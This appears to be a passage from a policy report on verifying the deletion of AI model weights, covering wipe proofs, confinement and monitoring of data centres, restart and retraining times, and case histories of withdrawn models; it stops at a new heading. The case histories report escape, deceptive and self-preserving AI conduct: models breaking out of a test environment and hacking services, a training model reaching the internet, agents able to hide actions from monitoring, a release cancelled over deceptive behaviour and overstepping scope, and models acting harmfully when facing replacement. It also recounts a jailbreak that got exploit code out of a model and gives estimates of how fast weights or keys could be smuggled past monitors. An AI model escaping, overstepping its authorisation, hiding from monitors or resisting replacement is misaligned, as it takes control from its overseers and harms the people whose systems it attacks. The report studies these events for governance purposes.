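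The main drawback of such chains is the number of extra labels they need. In a first calculation, filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) required about 2,000 times as many labels as the memory could hold, and would have taken 61 hours. Splitting the memory into sections, each with a chain just long enough to outlast the time limit, made the wipe far quicker. Scaled up to one server tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, this method would take about 43 minutes to wipe the working memory. Disks are much slower. A test drive rated at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 over a full terabyte, and at that speed a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk would need more than 24 hours. The group has already corrected its figures once and has not measured a full GB200 system.

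These delays are tolerable for a one-off deletion, and AI weights are large enough to be hard to hide. If a rack with 500 terabytes of storage still held a one-terabyte model, the model would take up 0.2 per cent of the storage. By the formula above, about 3,450 questions would reduce the rack's chance of passing to 0.1 per cent. At a millisecond each, the questions would take under four seconds, though the verifier also has to compute the correct answers. Some memory will always be left unwiped, because the device needs it for the program that carries out the wipe. samdorey expects to reduce this to less than one gibibyte, or about a thousandth of the one-terabyte model.

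The two assumptions are harder to satisfy in a data centre than on a workbench. In one millisecond a signal can travel up to 150 kilometres and back, so the time limit excludes a helper in another country but not one in the next room. Inspectors have to wipe all connected memory at once, including that of the network switches, because otherwise the owner could move the file from machine to machine. They also need a reliable inventory of that memory.

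A stricter time limit might show which server an answer came from. Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, estimates that reading a server's own memory takes 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one to two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing probe on the network can tell the two apart. The alternative is to physically disconnect the machines, which inspectors inside the building could watch.

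*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) includes a less demanding test, which checks whether data is in a GPU's own memory by making the chip hash it at a speed that depends on memory bandwidth. The test works without trusting the chip or the computer that controls it, but the paper presents the result as an indicator, not a proof.

### Destroying the key instead of the file

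If a holder stores a file only in encrypted form, destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, including stolen copies and forgotten backups whose location nobody knows. Li and Ni credit the idea to the cryptographers Boneh and Lipton, and note that it suits data with many backups. A modern key may be 256 bits (32 bytes) long, so the holder has to delete 32 bytes instead of a terabyte.

This works only if nobody has ever stored the data unencrypted or copied the key, and if the encryption holds indefinitely. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf point out that an adversary can keep an encrypted message until advances in computing or mathematics make the encryption obsolete.

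Existing weights are unlikely to meet the first condition, because training produces many copies of them and ordinary chips have to decrypt weights before computing with them. The second condition requires the holder to prove that no copy of the key exists, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. Li and Ni warn that forgetting a key is itself difficult. The key's small size may even make the proof harder, because a key fits on a slip of paper or in the small part of a server that a memory wipe cannot reach.

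Li and Ni propose SevDel, a cloud storage system intended to meet both conditions. The provider encrypts a customer's file inside an enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor, and keeps the key there. The customer checks random samples of the encrypted file using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the encryption is correct without revealing the data. To delete the file, the provider destroys the enclave and the key. The provider also pays a deposit, part of which goes to the customer if the encrypted file turns up elsewhere.

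The design protects customers against outside thieves and dishonest employees. Li and Ni assume that the provider is rational and will honour its contract. This is reasonable for a business that wants to keep its customers, but an arms-control inspector has to consider that the data centre's owner may be cheating. In SevDel, the provider receives the file before encrypting it, and the zero-knowledge proof cannot show that it kept no unencrypted copy. Financial penalties are also a weak deterrent for a government that expects a strategic advantage from cheating.

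### Deletion in quantum cryptography

Copying ordinary data leaves no trace, but nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, and reading one in the wrong way changes it. Cryptographers use these quantum properties for certified deletion, in which a storage provider produces evidence that it has destroyed data it held.

In Coiteux-Roy and Wolf's protocol, the user sends a message to the provider as a series of qubits, each carrying one bit. A qubit can be written in one of two settings. Reading it in the same setting gives the correct bit, while reading it in the other gives a random result and destroys the original. The user writes the message in the first setting and inserts trap bits, written in the second, at secret positions. To delete the message, the provider reads every qubit in the second setting and publishes the results. This destroys the message, but the results for the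 traps should match what the user wrote. If the provider had secretly read some qubits in the first setting beforehand, each trap among them would have only an even chance of matching.

A provider that secretly read all of a 10,000-bit message with 100 traps would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of passing the check. It would pass about 0.6 per cent of the time if it read a tenth of the message, and about 99.5 per cent of the time if it read a single bit. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf therefore claim only partial security for their protocol, which they call naive, and leave open how to fix this weakness.

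Even a perfect protocol of this kind could not prove that existing weights had been deleted. The user must encode the data in quantum form before the provider receives it. An AI developer computes its weights as classical data on conventional chips and can copy them before encoding them. If the developer later encoded the weights as qubits and deleted the qubits, it would prove only that the quantum version was gone. Running the model on conventional chips would also require turning the weights back into classical data.

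### Removing what a model has learned

Machine unlearning is also called deletion, but it keeps the model. It changes the weights so that some of the training data no longer influences the outputs, for example after a person asks a company to remove private information. In a negotiation, a state could similarly promise to remove a dangerous skill from a model and keep the rest.

*Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) describes a method for removing private facts that a model learned before its safety training, without weakening its refusals of harmful requests. The paper warns that such a method could create false assurance about deletion. It recommends testing whether the model has forgotten the facts with questions not used in the removal, checking that the refusals still work, and keeping logs that link each change to the actual training history.

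Such tests are better at showing that unlearning failed than at proving that it worked. A correct answer shows that the model still has the information, but a wrong one may only mean that the tester asked the wrong question. The logs help only if the tester trusts whoever keeps them. Even if unlearning worked perfectly, the developer could have saved the earlier weights. To rely on unlearning, the other side would still need proof that no copy of those weights remained.

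### Weights under control from the first training step

Most of these difficulties arise because developers have had free access to their weights. If a model's weights instead never left a confined, encrypted system from the first training step, inspectors could later wipe that system, destroy the keys and have some reason to believe that nothing remained.

Several proposals describe parts of such a system. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) suggests AI chips with built-in hardware that enforces agreed rules. One rule could be to encrypt weights so that only specific other chips of this kind can use them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a design in which only specified chips can read the chips' communications, and estimates that this type of hardware is two to five years away. It also describes a simpler measure, which it estimates could be ready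 within a year, in which training starts from random weights that a verifier can reproduce. The measure is meant to stop developers from splitting a large training run into small ones, but it would also show that a confined run did not start from a model with copies outside.

Monitors would also have to watch what data leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps record a hash of everything that passes, and an auditor can later demand the matching data and check it. A separate gateway device removes hidden signals that this check would miss. The aim is to make it infeasible to smuggle results out through the monitored cables.

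The large size of model weights also makes them slow to smuggle out. If monitors could limit hidden communication to 1,000 bits per second, smuggling out a terabyte would take about 250 years. At a million bits per second, it would take about three months. But someone could smuggle out a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second even at the lower rate, so the owner should not be allowed to keep encrypted copies outside, where a leaked key could unlock them.

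Researchers disagree about how far to trust the hardware. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* is fairly hopeful about trusted execution environments, the general name for enclaves and similar protected areas. Early versions had little memory and needed specially written software, but newer ones can protect a whole virtual machine. Monfared and colleagues consider them insufficient against well-resourced attackers. They cite repeated successful attacks on Intel's and AMD's versions, and note that Nvidia explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats its version is meant to withstand. Such hardware may be good enough against a thief who has broken into the network, but it is much harder to protect against a government that owns the building and has years to study the chips.

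Cankaya avoids relying on any one supplier. He assumes that a government and all its companies may be working together to cheat, and he would treat any chip that a party did not make itself as untrusted, even after inspection. In his design, devices from different suppliers check each other's results, while guards, cameras and sensors watch the building for tampering and for suspicious radio or sound signals. The design is meant to monitor how AI systems are used, but a confined model would need much the same protection. Before anyone could rely on its deletion, they would have to trust that

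- the inventory included every device in the facility that could store data
- the chips and monitoring equipment worked as described, with no hidden functions
- nobody had carried out a storage device or sent out the weights unnoticed, at any time since training began
- the owner had never held a usable copy of the key, for instance because several governments each held a part of it, as in some escrow proposals
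- the owner had not trained the same model on undeclared computers elsewhere.

Cankaya argues that inspectors do not need perfect security, because a state that cheats in secret has to avoid detection every time. This makes sense for activities that a cheat has to repeat, such as running a banned model every day. But a state needs to copy weights only once, and the benefit is permanent. Inspectors would have to detect that single attempt, or at least make detection likely enough to deter it. The longer a model was in use before its deletion, the more opportunities its owner would have had to copy its weights.

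None of this works for a model whose developer has already had free access to the weights. If a model has been confined from the start, it could be successfully deleted, but its owner would still have the training data, code and experience needed to train it again. Retraining would take many chips and a lot of time, so deletion would work much like down-blending.

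## How fast a stored model can be used again

Deleting a model delays its return by the time its owner would need to train it again, minus the time needed to restart it from a stored copy. The argument for fragility is based on the assumption that a restart takes days. In July 2026 engineers downloaded and started one of the largest openly published models in under an hour. Training a frontier model again would take months on a very large cluster and years on a smaller one, but the delay from deletion shrinks as training becomes cheaper.

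### Fitting a model into memory

AI chips compute with weights held in their own memory, so restarting a stored model begins with copying its weights there from storage. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes an openly published model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they take up 1.05 terabytes. Copying them takes 105 seconds from storage that reads 10 gigabytes a second and about 18 minutes from a portable drive that reads one gigabyte a second.

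An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them hold 1,280 gigabytes. The weights would fill 82 per cent of this and leave about 14 gigabytes per chip. That space is needed mainly for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for each conversation so that the chips don't have to process the whole text again for every new word. Long documents and simultaneous users fill it quickly. *Kimi K2 Instruct*, from the developers of vLLM, a common program for running models, likewise gives sixteen chips as the smallest unit for a model of this size. One draft treaty would require monitoring of clusters larger than sixteen H100s.

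Storing each parameter in fewer bits shrinks the file. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but takes up 1.56 terabytes, because most of the parameters are stored in about four bits each. The model uses 104 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), but the selection changes from token to token, so all 2.8 trillion have to be in memory. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the model barely fits on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and needs at least sixteen B200s, which have less memory.

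Engineers also have to divide the model evenly across chips. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from the chip-rental company Hyperstack, says Kimi K3's dimensions allow a split across 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 chips. On H100s, a 16-way split would put more weights on each chip than it can hold, so only the 32-way split works.

### From stored file to working model

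To restart a stored model, the software has to load the weights, start its processes, compile the model for the chip and measure free memory. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, timed these steps for six small models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model took 57 to 85 seconds to start, and loading the weights took only 5 to 11 per cent of that time. Dividing file size by disk speed would therefore have badly underestimated the total.

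Larger models take longer to start, but still only minutes. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports start times of about 160 seconds for models with around 70 billion parameters and about 300 seconds for those above 400 billion. The paper's own software made starts up to 7.2 times faster.

Hyperstack documented a complete restart of Kimi K3 on 28 July 2026, the day after Moonshot published the weights. The restart used 32 H100s in four machines, although the official guidance for the model didn't list the H100.

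- Setting up the machines took about 8 minutes.
- Downloading the weights to all four machines took about 32 minutes, and checking them less than one.
- Starting the model took 11 minutes, of which loading the weights took a little over five.

The whole process took about 52 minutes and cost about 55 dollars. Hyperstack, which sells this service, reported a single run, and the total leaves out the time its engineers spent finding settings that worked. But it published the commands and logs, so others can repeat the run. A holder who already had the weights on local disks would skip the download and could have the model running in well under half an hour.

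If the chips are already running a model of the same design, the holder only has to replace the weights. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) compares ways to do this for a one-terabyte model. Reading the weights from disk takes several minutes, broadcasting them from other chips about 50 seconds, and sending them directly from chip to chip about 1.2 seconds. Moonshot AI's *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026) reports that updating a model of this size across thousands of chips takes about 20 seconds. Developers built these tools for training, in which the weights change constantly, but a data centre operator running a permitted model could use them to switch to a forbidden model of the same design within a minute.

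Redeployment needs no training data, and one experienced engineer could probably follow Hyperstack's instructions. Writing the software to run a new model design takes more people. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) credits engineers from Moonshot, Nvidia, AMD and several other companies. They only had to do this work once, and anyone who runs the model now benefits from it.

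### One copy and many copies

Hyperstack's cheap restart was slow to run, with the model writing 5.8 tokens a second for one user and 14 a second in total for four users at once. The advertised context window was a million tokens, but according to the server's log it had memory for only about 140,000 across all conversations. vLLM measured 118 tokens a second for one user on sixteen newer GB300 chips, and 370 with a small helper model that drafts several tokens at a time for the large one to check.

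Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for commercial use, according to GMI Cloud's *Kimi K3*. In the most efficient setup LMSYS tested, each chip handled 2,808 tokens a second, a figure that normally includes both the text a model reads and the text it writes. At this rate, 100,000 copies running at once and each handling 50 tokens a second would need about 1,800 chips. They would need more if each copy had to respond quickly.

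Whether one copy is dangerous depends on the capability an agreement forbids. Even at 5.8 tokens a second, a model writes about half a million tokens a day, which may be enough for someone who wants help with a single weapon design. A government that wanted to automate its AI research would need at least thousands of copies. For the weapon design, breakout time is the restart time, provided the holder has a few dozen chips. For automated research, it also includes the time to free up or build a large cluster, which is harder to hide.

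### Fine-tuning a stored model

Many holders would want to change a stored model before using it, for instance to improve one skill or remove safeguards. The cheapest common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers, called an adapter, that modifies their effect. LMSYS used LoRA to train Kimi K3 on mathematics problems for 12 hours with 64 GB300 chips. The model wrote 64 answers at each of 60 steps, and the training reinforced the better ones. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, rose from 13 to 23.

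Part of this gain may come from the model learning to write shorter answers, because the test cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens and counted a correct solution that ran over the limit as wrong. The run does show that a holder can substantially change the behaviour of a very large model overnight, with a few thousand sampled answers and a cluster about four times the size needed to run it well. It doesn't show what removing safeguards would take, since that is a different task with different data. The engineers had to write special training software for the model and check carefully that it worked. A later user who had that software would need a much smaller team.

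Retraining all the weights takes more memory. Spheron, another company that rents out chips, estimates that LoRA needs about one and a half times the memory of inference, and full fine-tuning about four times. The estimate for full fine-tuning is too low for a model stored at four bits per parameter. The usual training method keeps about 16 bytes for each parameter, which comes to 45 terabytes for Kimi K3, or the memory of about 150 GB300s. LoRA also makes it easier to cheat on a ban on modification, because the permitted file stays unchanged and the adapter is a small separate file that is easy to hide.

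### Further training and retraining

Making a stored model much stronger requires a cluster closer in size to the one that first trained it. Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, runs on a single machine with eight H200 chips, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*. But IntuitionLabs' *Mistral Large 3* reports that Mistral trained it on about 3,000.

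For further training and for retraining alike, the time follows from

time = *C* / (*N* × *s*)

where *C* is the total computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), *N* the number of chips and *s* the useful speed of each chip. Suppose that a model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* thinks the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ and finds that training computation has grown about fivefold a year, so this is roughly one year further along the trend. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and 4 × 10¹⁴ is a reasonable figure for a large training run. With 100,000 chips, retraining takes 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days. With 10,000 chips it takes about four years.

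Further training with a tenth of the original computation would take two weeks on 100,000 chips and about sixteen months on 3,000. It also needs people with experience of large training runs and new data, such as fresh text or problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers rarely publish how many people such work takes. Barnett thinks so few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier that a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without being noticed.

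The retraining times apply only if the owner still has the training data, the code and the staff, and the chips are installed and available. They cover the final run and exclude experiments, failed attempts, later fine-tuning and time lost to breakdowns. If the owner had lost the data or the staff, retraining would take longer. It would be much quicker if the deletion had missed a checkpoint from the original training. From a checkpoint made nine tenths of the way through, 100,000 chips could finish the model in about two weeks.

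Deleting stored weights delays those with the fewest chips the most. A thief with sixteen H100s can run a stolen one-terabyte model but would need about 2,500 years to train one with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Deletion would delay a leading company with 100,000 chips by about five months, the time it would need to retrain the model. Down-blending enriched uranium similarly causes a longer delay for the party with less enrichment capacity.

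The number of chips in this calculation may also grow while an agreement is in force. At the growth rate Gan assumes, 145 days would fall to 36 after one year. An agreement that freezes the number of chips would prevent this.

### Cheaper training

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Estimates of how quickly this happens differ by a factor of twenty. For a model that would take four years to retrain on 10,000 chips today, they lead to very different futures:

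| Efficiency gain per year | Retraining after one year | Retraining after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 16 months | 5 months |
| 6 times | 8 months | 40 days |
| 16 times | 3 months | 6 days |
| 60 times | 24 days | 10 hours |

The lowest estimate, a gain of about 2.7 times a year, is based on the longest record. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. The margin of error runs from about 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. A separate estimate, based on falling prices for running open models, is 3.2 times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists figures like these alongside a guess of about four times by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The figures are close, but they support each other less than they seem to, because the price of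 running a model differs from the cost of training one.

Progress appears to be faster for newer models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold a year for modern systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compares models that reached the same capability at different dates and finds a median of about tenfold a year. The estimates range from twofold to 400-fold, however, and the paper calls this method quite unreliable.

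The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which examines the most efficient models from 2023 to 2025 and finds a gain of 16 to 60 times per year. Unlike the study of 231 models, it includes improvements made after pretraining. Some readers of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought 60 times was an overestimate. Catch-up progress is still the relevant measure after a deletion, because the owner wants to match a model that has already existed. If some of the more efficient models learned from the outputs of stronger ones, part of the estimated gain would be available only while the stronger models, or records of their outputs, still existed.

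Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the true rate is severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but that relaxing a statistical assumption can change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better training data. That would make deletion less effective, because a developer who deletes a model's weights can still keep the improved data.

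These rates might not continue under an agreement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. A well-known estimate puts them at 22,000-fold over a decade, but they may have been only 20-fold for very small training runs. Most of the gain at large scale came from switching to the transformer design that current language models use and from better balancing model size and data. A secret laboratory with few chips might therefore benefit much less from published research than the headline rates imply.

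*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes this further with a simple model in which progress stops once computing power stops growing. It also suggests another explanation for the evidence, which is that researchers may have developed methods that favour large runs because they expected ever larger ones. If chips became scarce, they might look for methods that suit small runs, and a cap on chips would then slow progress for a while without ending it. The ten-hour retraining time in the last row of the table is best read as a warning about extrapolation. But even if training efficiency improves only threefold a year, an owner with 10,000 chips could after about two years retrain the model as quickly as an owner with 100,000 can today.

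### Distillation and open weights

An owner may not have to repeat the original training to replace a deleted model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. If the owner saved enough of the model's answers before deleting it, those answers could help train a replacement. A search for the weights would not find the saved answers.

Suppose the owner has Kimi K3 produce a trillion tokens before deleting it. At the best rate that LMSYS measured, 1,000 chips could do this in about four days. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so training a new model with 52 billion active parameters on this text would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the computation of the full training run. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 chips would need about nine days. It is uncertain how close the new model would come to the old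 one, especially on skills that the saved text doesn't cover. The owner would do better to start from an existing model than from random numbers.

Distillation can also make a model cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut the cost of inference about tenfold through distillation and longer training, if they use ten to a hundred times more computation for training. An owner planning to use a forbidden model widely but secretly might do the extra training in advance, because a smaller model needs fewer hidden chips.

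Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, limit what deletion can achieve. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it came just behind two leading closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Benchmark scores can hide differences in reliability, and closed models have improved since. But if a company had then deleted a model of about Kimi K3's ability, a government could still have had a similar one running within the hour. Deletion delays access to a capability only until an open-weight model offers it, so an agreement that relies on deletion also has to restrict the publication of weights.

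### How stored models age

A stored model can lose its value even though the file doesn't decay as a machine does. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that the cheapest current models match the best models from three months earlier on most tests of professional and agentic tasks. Companies therefore replace their models quickly. Mistral released Mistral Large 2.0 in July 2024 and retired it in March 2025, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 2.0* (2024). Its successor, Mistral Large 3, came out in December 2025, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) lists it as deprecated from October 2026, which means customers should move to a newer model.

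While development continues, a secret copy of a two-year-old model gives its holder little that a newer, cheaper model wouldn't. During an effective halt, nobody trains anything better, so the stored model remains among the strongest in the world. Its holder can also improve it with fine-tuning and new software. Retained weights therefore keep most of their value during a halt, when the other side is relying on there being no such copies.

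The practical obstacles to using an old file are smaller. Weights are useless without code that reproduces the model's design, and Kimi K3 differed from earlier designs in so many ways that engineers had to write new software for much of it. When Kimi K3 was released, vLLM could offer only ready-made software packages for it, because the model depended on unfinished components. The package that Hyperstack used is 13.3 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of the size of the weights. A holder who plans ahead can store the package with the weights, along with some of the chips it was written for. A thief who takes only the weights of a private model may have to reconstruct the code.

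Running a stored model can depend on details that are easy to overlook. Kimi K3 reasons in a hidden passage before it answers, and the software has to return this passage to the model at the next turn of a conversation. Hyperstack reports that, according to Moonshot's documentation, answer quality may otherwise become very unstable. Someone who restarted the model years later without that instruction might think the file was damaged. With the documentation and one or two people who had run the model before, such problems would probably take days to solve.

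### Restart and retraining times

The measured times below assume the chips are available. The calculated times assume 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip and an original training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Task | Chips | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the weights of a running one-trillion-parameter model | Thousands | About 20 seconds | Moonshot AI |
| Start a model with more than 400 billion parameters | Not stated | About 5 minutes | Yuan and colleagues |
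| Start Kimi K3 from local disks | 32 H100s | 11 minutes | Hyperstack |
| Rent machines, download Kimi K3 and start it | 32 H100s | 52 minutes | Hyperstack |
| Fine-tune Kimi K3 with LoRA | 64 GB300s | 12 hours | LMSYS |
| Further training with a tenth of the original computation | 100,000 H100s | 2 weeks | Calculation |
| Retrain from the beginning | 100,000 H100s | 145 days | Calculation |
| Retrain from the beginning | 10,000 H100s | 4 years | Calculation |
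| Retrain after two years of threefold annual efficiency gains | 10,000 H100s | 5 months | Calculation |

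## What companies and regulators have done with withdrawn models

AI companies have withdrawn models or stopped training them several times since 2025, and have often reversed the decision within days or weeks. Most of that time went on safeguards, security repairs and negotiations with officials, and restarting the software seems to have taken little of it. In none of these cases did a rival state check a promise to delete weights. The cases are therefore evidence of how companies holding weights behave when they answer to customers and their own government, but little evidence of how well an inspectorate would work.

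### Withdrawals that companies reversed

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users excessively. It began to undo the update on 28 April. The company said restoring the earlier version took about 24 hours, partly because it wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI could restore that version only because it had kept the weights, which is normal practice for software that may have to be rolled back.

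OpenAI removed GPT-4o and other older models from the ChatGPT menu on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to GPT-4o's manner. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that paying subscribers could have it back, and it returned within days. OpenAI hardly had to restart the model, because software developers had been able to use it through the company's programming interface all along. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. OpenAI did not mention destroying the weights in the announcement.

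The US government forced the next withdrawal. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small number of trusted partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On 12 June the government placed both models under export controls. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

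The government lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Some US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after an approval on 26 June. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, which it said stopped the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. US government researchers tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic had also tested older and weaker models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities.

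Anthropic mentions no demand to delete the weights or hand them over, and it later restored the same models it had withdrawn. The order restricted who could use them, which suited the government's aim of better safeguards and a quick return to service. For those 18 days, though, Fable 5 was a latent capability, because Anthropic kept it in working order and could offer it worldwide within a day of getting permission. Outsiders could easily see that the public service had stopped, but they had no comparable way to see what Anthropic ran internally.

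### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses affected training and internal use, which are harder for outsiders to observe than a public service. In July 2026 its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI says that immediately afterwards it paused inference with frontier models in its research clusters where the models could execute code. It also stopped part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to good results.

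That second measure lasted two weeks and applied to the latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced it on 18 August, the company's largest planned runs were still on hold, while smaller training and evaluations continued. OpenAI was also cautious because there was early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI restarted one large run on 28 August after tightening the requirements for training environments, but some smaller experiments stayed on hold, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

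The next pause began in September, after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet and reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and decided to train frontier models without any internet access until it had adequate safeguards. An opening that lets an agent out may also let data out, so these findings also matter for the idea of confining weights from the first training step.

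The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, according to its statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this only on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI broke no agreement, because it had set its own conditions for resuming. But a rival that was counting on the pause and relied on public announcements would have taken 22 days to detect that it had ended, twice as long as the pause itself.

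METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, had some access to OpenAI's systems for a pilot review earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported that they had found several weaknesses, one of which could have allowed agents to keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. Their review examined safeguards and was not designed to confirm that training had stopped, which would have required information about what the chips were doing.

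A developer that pauses a training run can resume it from the last checkpoint, and one that cancels a finished product can keep the weights. In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

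OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the product of pretraining, for further training. This would make commercial sense, since pretraining is the most expensive stage and developers usually try to correct the kinds of faults OpenAI described at later stages. On 17 November, nearly two months after shelving the earlier version, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as a new frontier model. Whether or not the new model was built on the same base, the public knew that the earlier one had been cancelled but had no way to find out what remained of it. Anthropic's postponements of 30 November likewise slowed its next model without requiring it to give up an existing one.

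### Promises to keep weights

On 4 November 2025 Anthropic publicly promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released to the public, and of every model it would in future put to significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Including internal models matters for inspection, because a list of a company's products would omit models that only its staff have used.

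Anthropic retires old models because the cost and complexity of offering them grow roughly in line with their number. Keeping the files is far cheaper, and the company calls its promise to do so a "small and low-cost first step". It says it mainly wants to avoid permanently losing options and to be able to offer past models again. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists the harms that retirement can do: some users lose a model they value, researchers lose the chance to study it, and there may be risks to safety and to the models' own welfare. The safety concern comes partly from tests with fictional scenarios, in which some Claude models behaved harmfully when they faced replacement. A model may have less reason to resist replacement if its files will be kept.

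Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, but the company kept it available to some users. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Anthropic attributed this exception to the model's popularity and made no similar promise for later models. The commitment therefore guarantees storage, but continued use still depends on cost and the company's choice.

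The promise also has an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement, according to Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a January 2026 document that sets out how they should behave and what the company owes them. A treaty that called for destroying certain models would conflict with Anthropic's policy, but a government could override that policy by turning the treaty into domestic law. In the constitution, Anthropic also says it will try to preserve the weights even after the company ceases to exist.

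Haggstrom reports in *On model weight preservation* that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights but thought more was needed. In his own post, *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz objects that the models' fate is tied to the company's, and suggests that Anthropic arrange for others to take over the weights if it fails and the weights are not yet safe to publish. This is a sensible precaution against losing a model, but inspectors would have another holder to watch, and the files would have changed hands during a bankruptcy.

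Anthropic's promise appears to be the most explicit of its kind. Other developers keep old weights without having promised to. OpenAI, for example, was able to return quickly to an earlier version of GPT-4o. Developers who publish their weights have in effect left preservation to everyone who downloads them. A promise to keep a model is much easier to check than a promise to delete one. A company can prove that it still has a model by running it for a few minutes, and an observer who kept some of the model's earlier answers can compare them with the new ones.

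Courts sometimes require companies to keep data, too. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. The order, which lasted until September, covered user data and not weights. But a model can also be evidence in a lawsuit, and a company could then be legally required both to destroy it and to preserve it.

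### Orders to delete models

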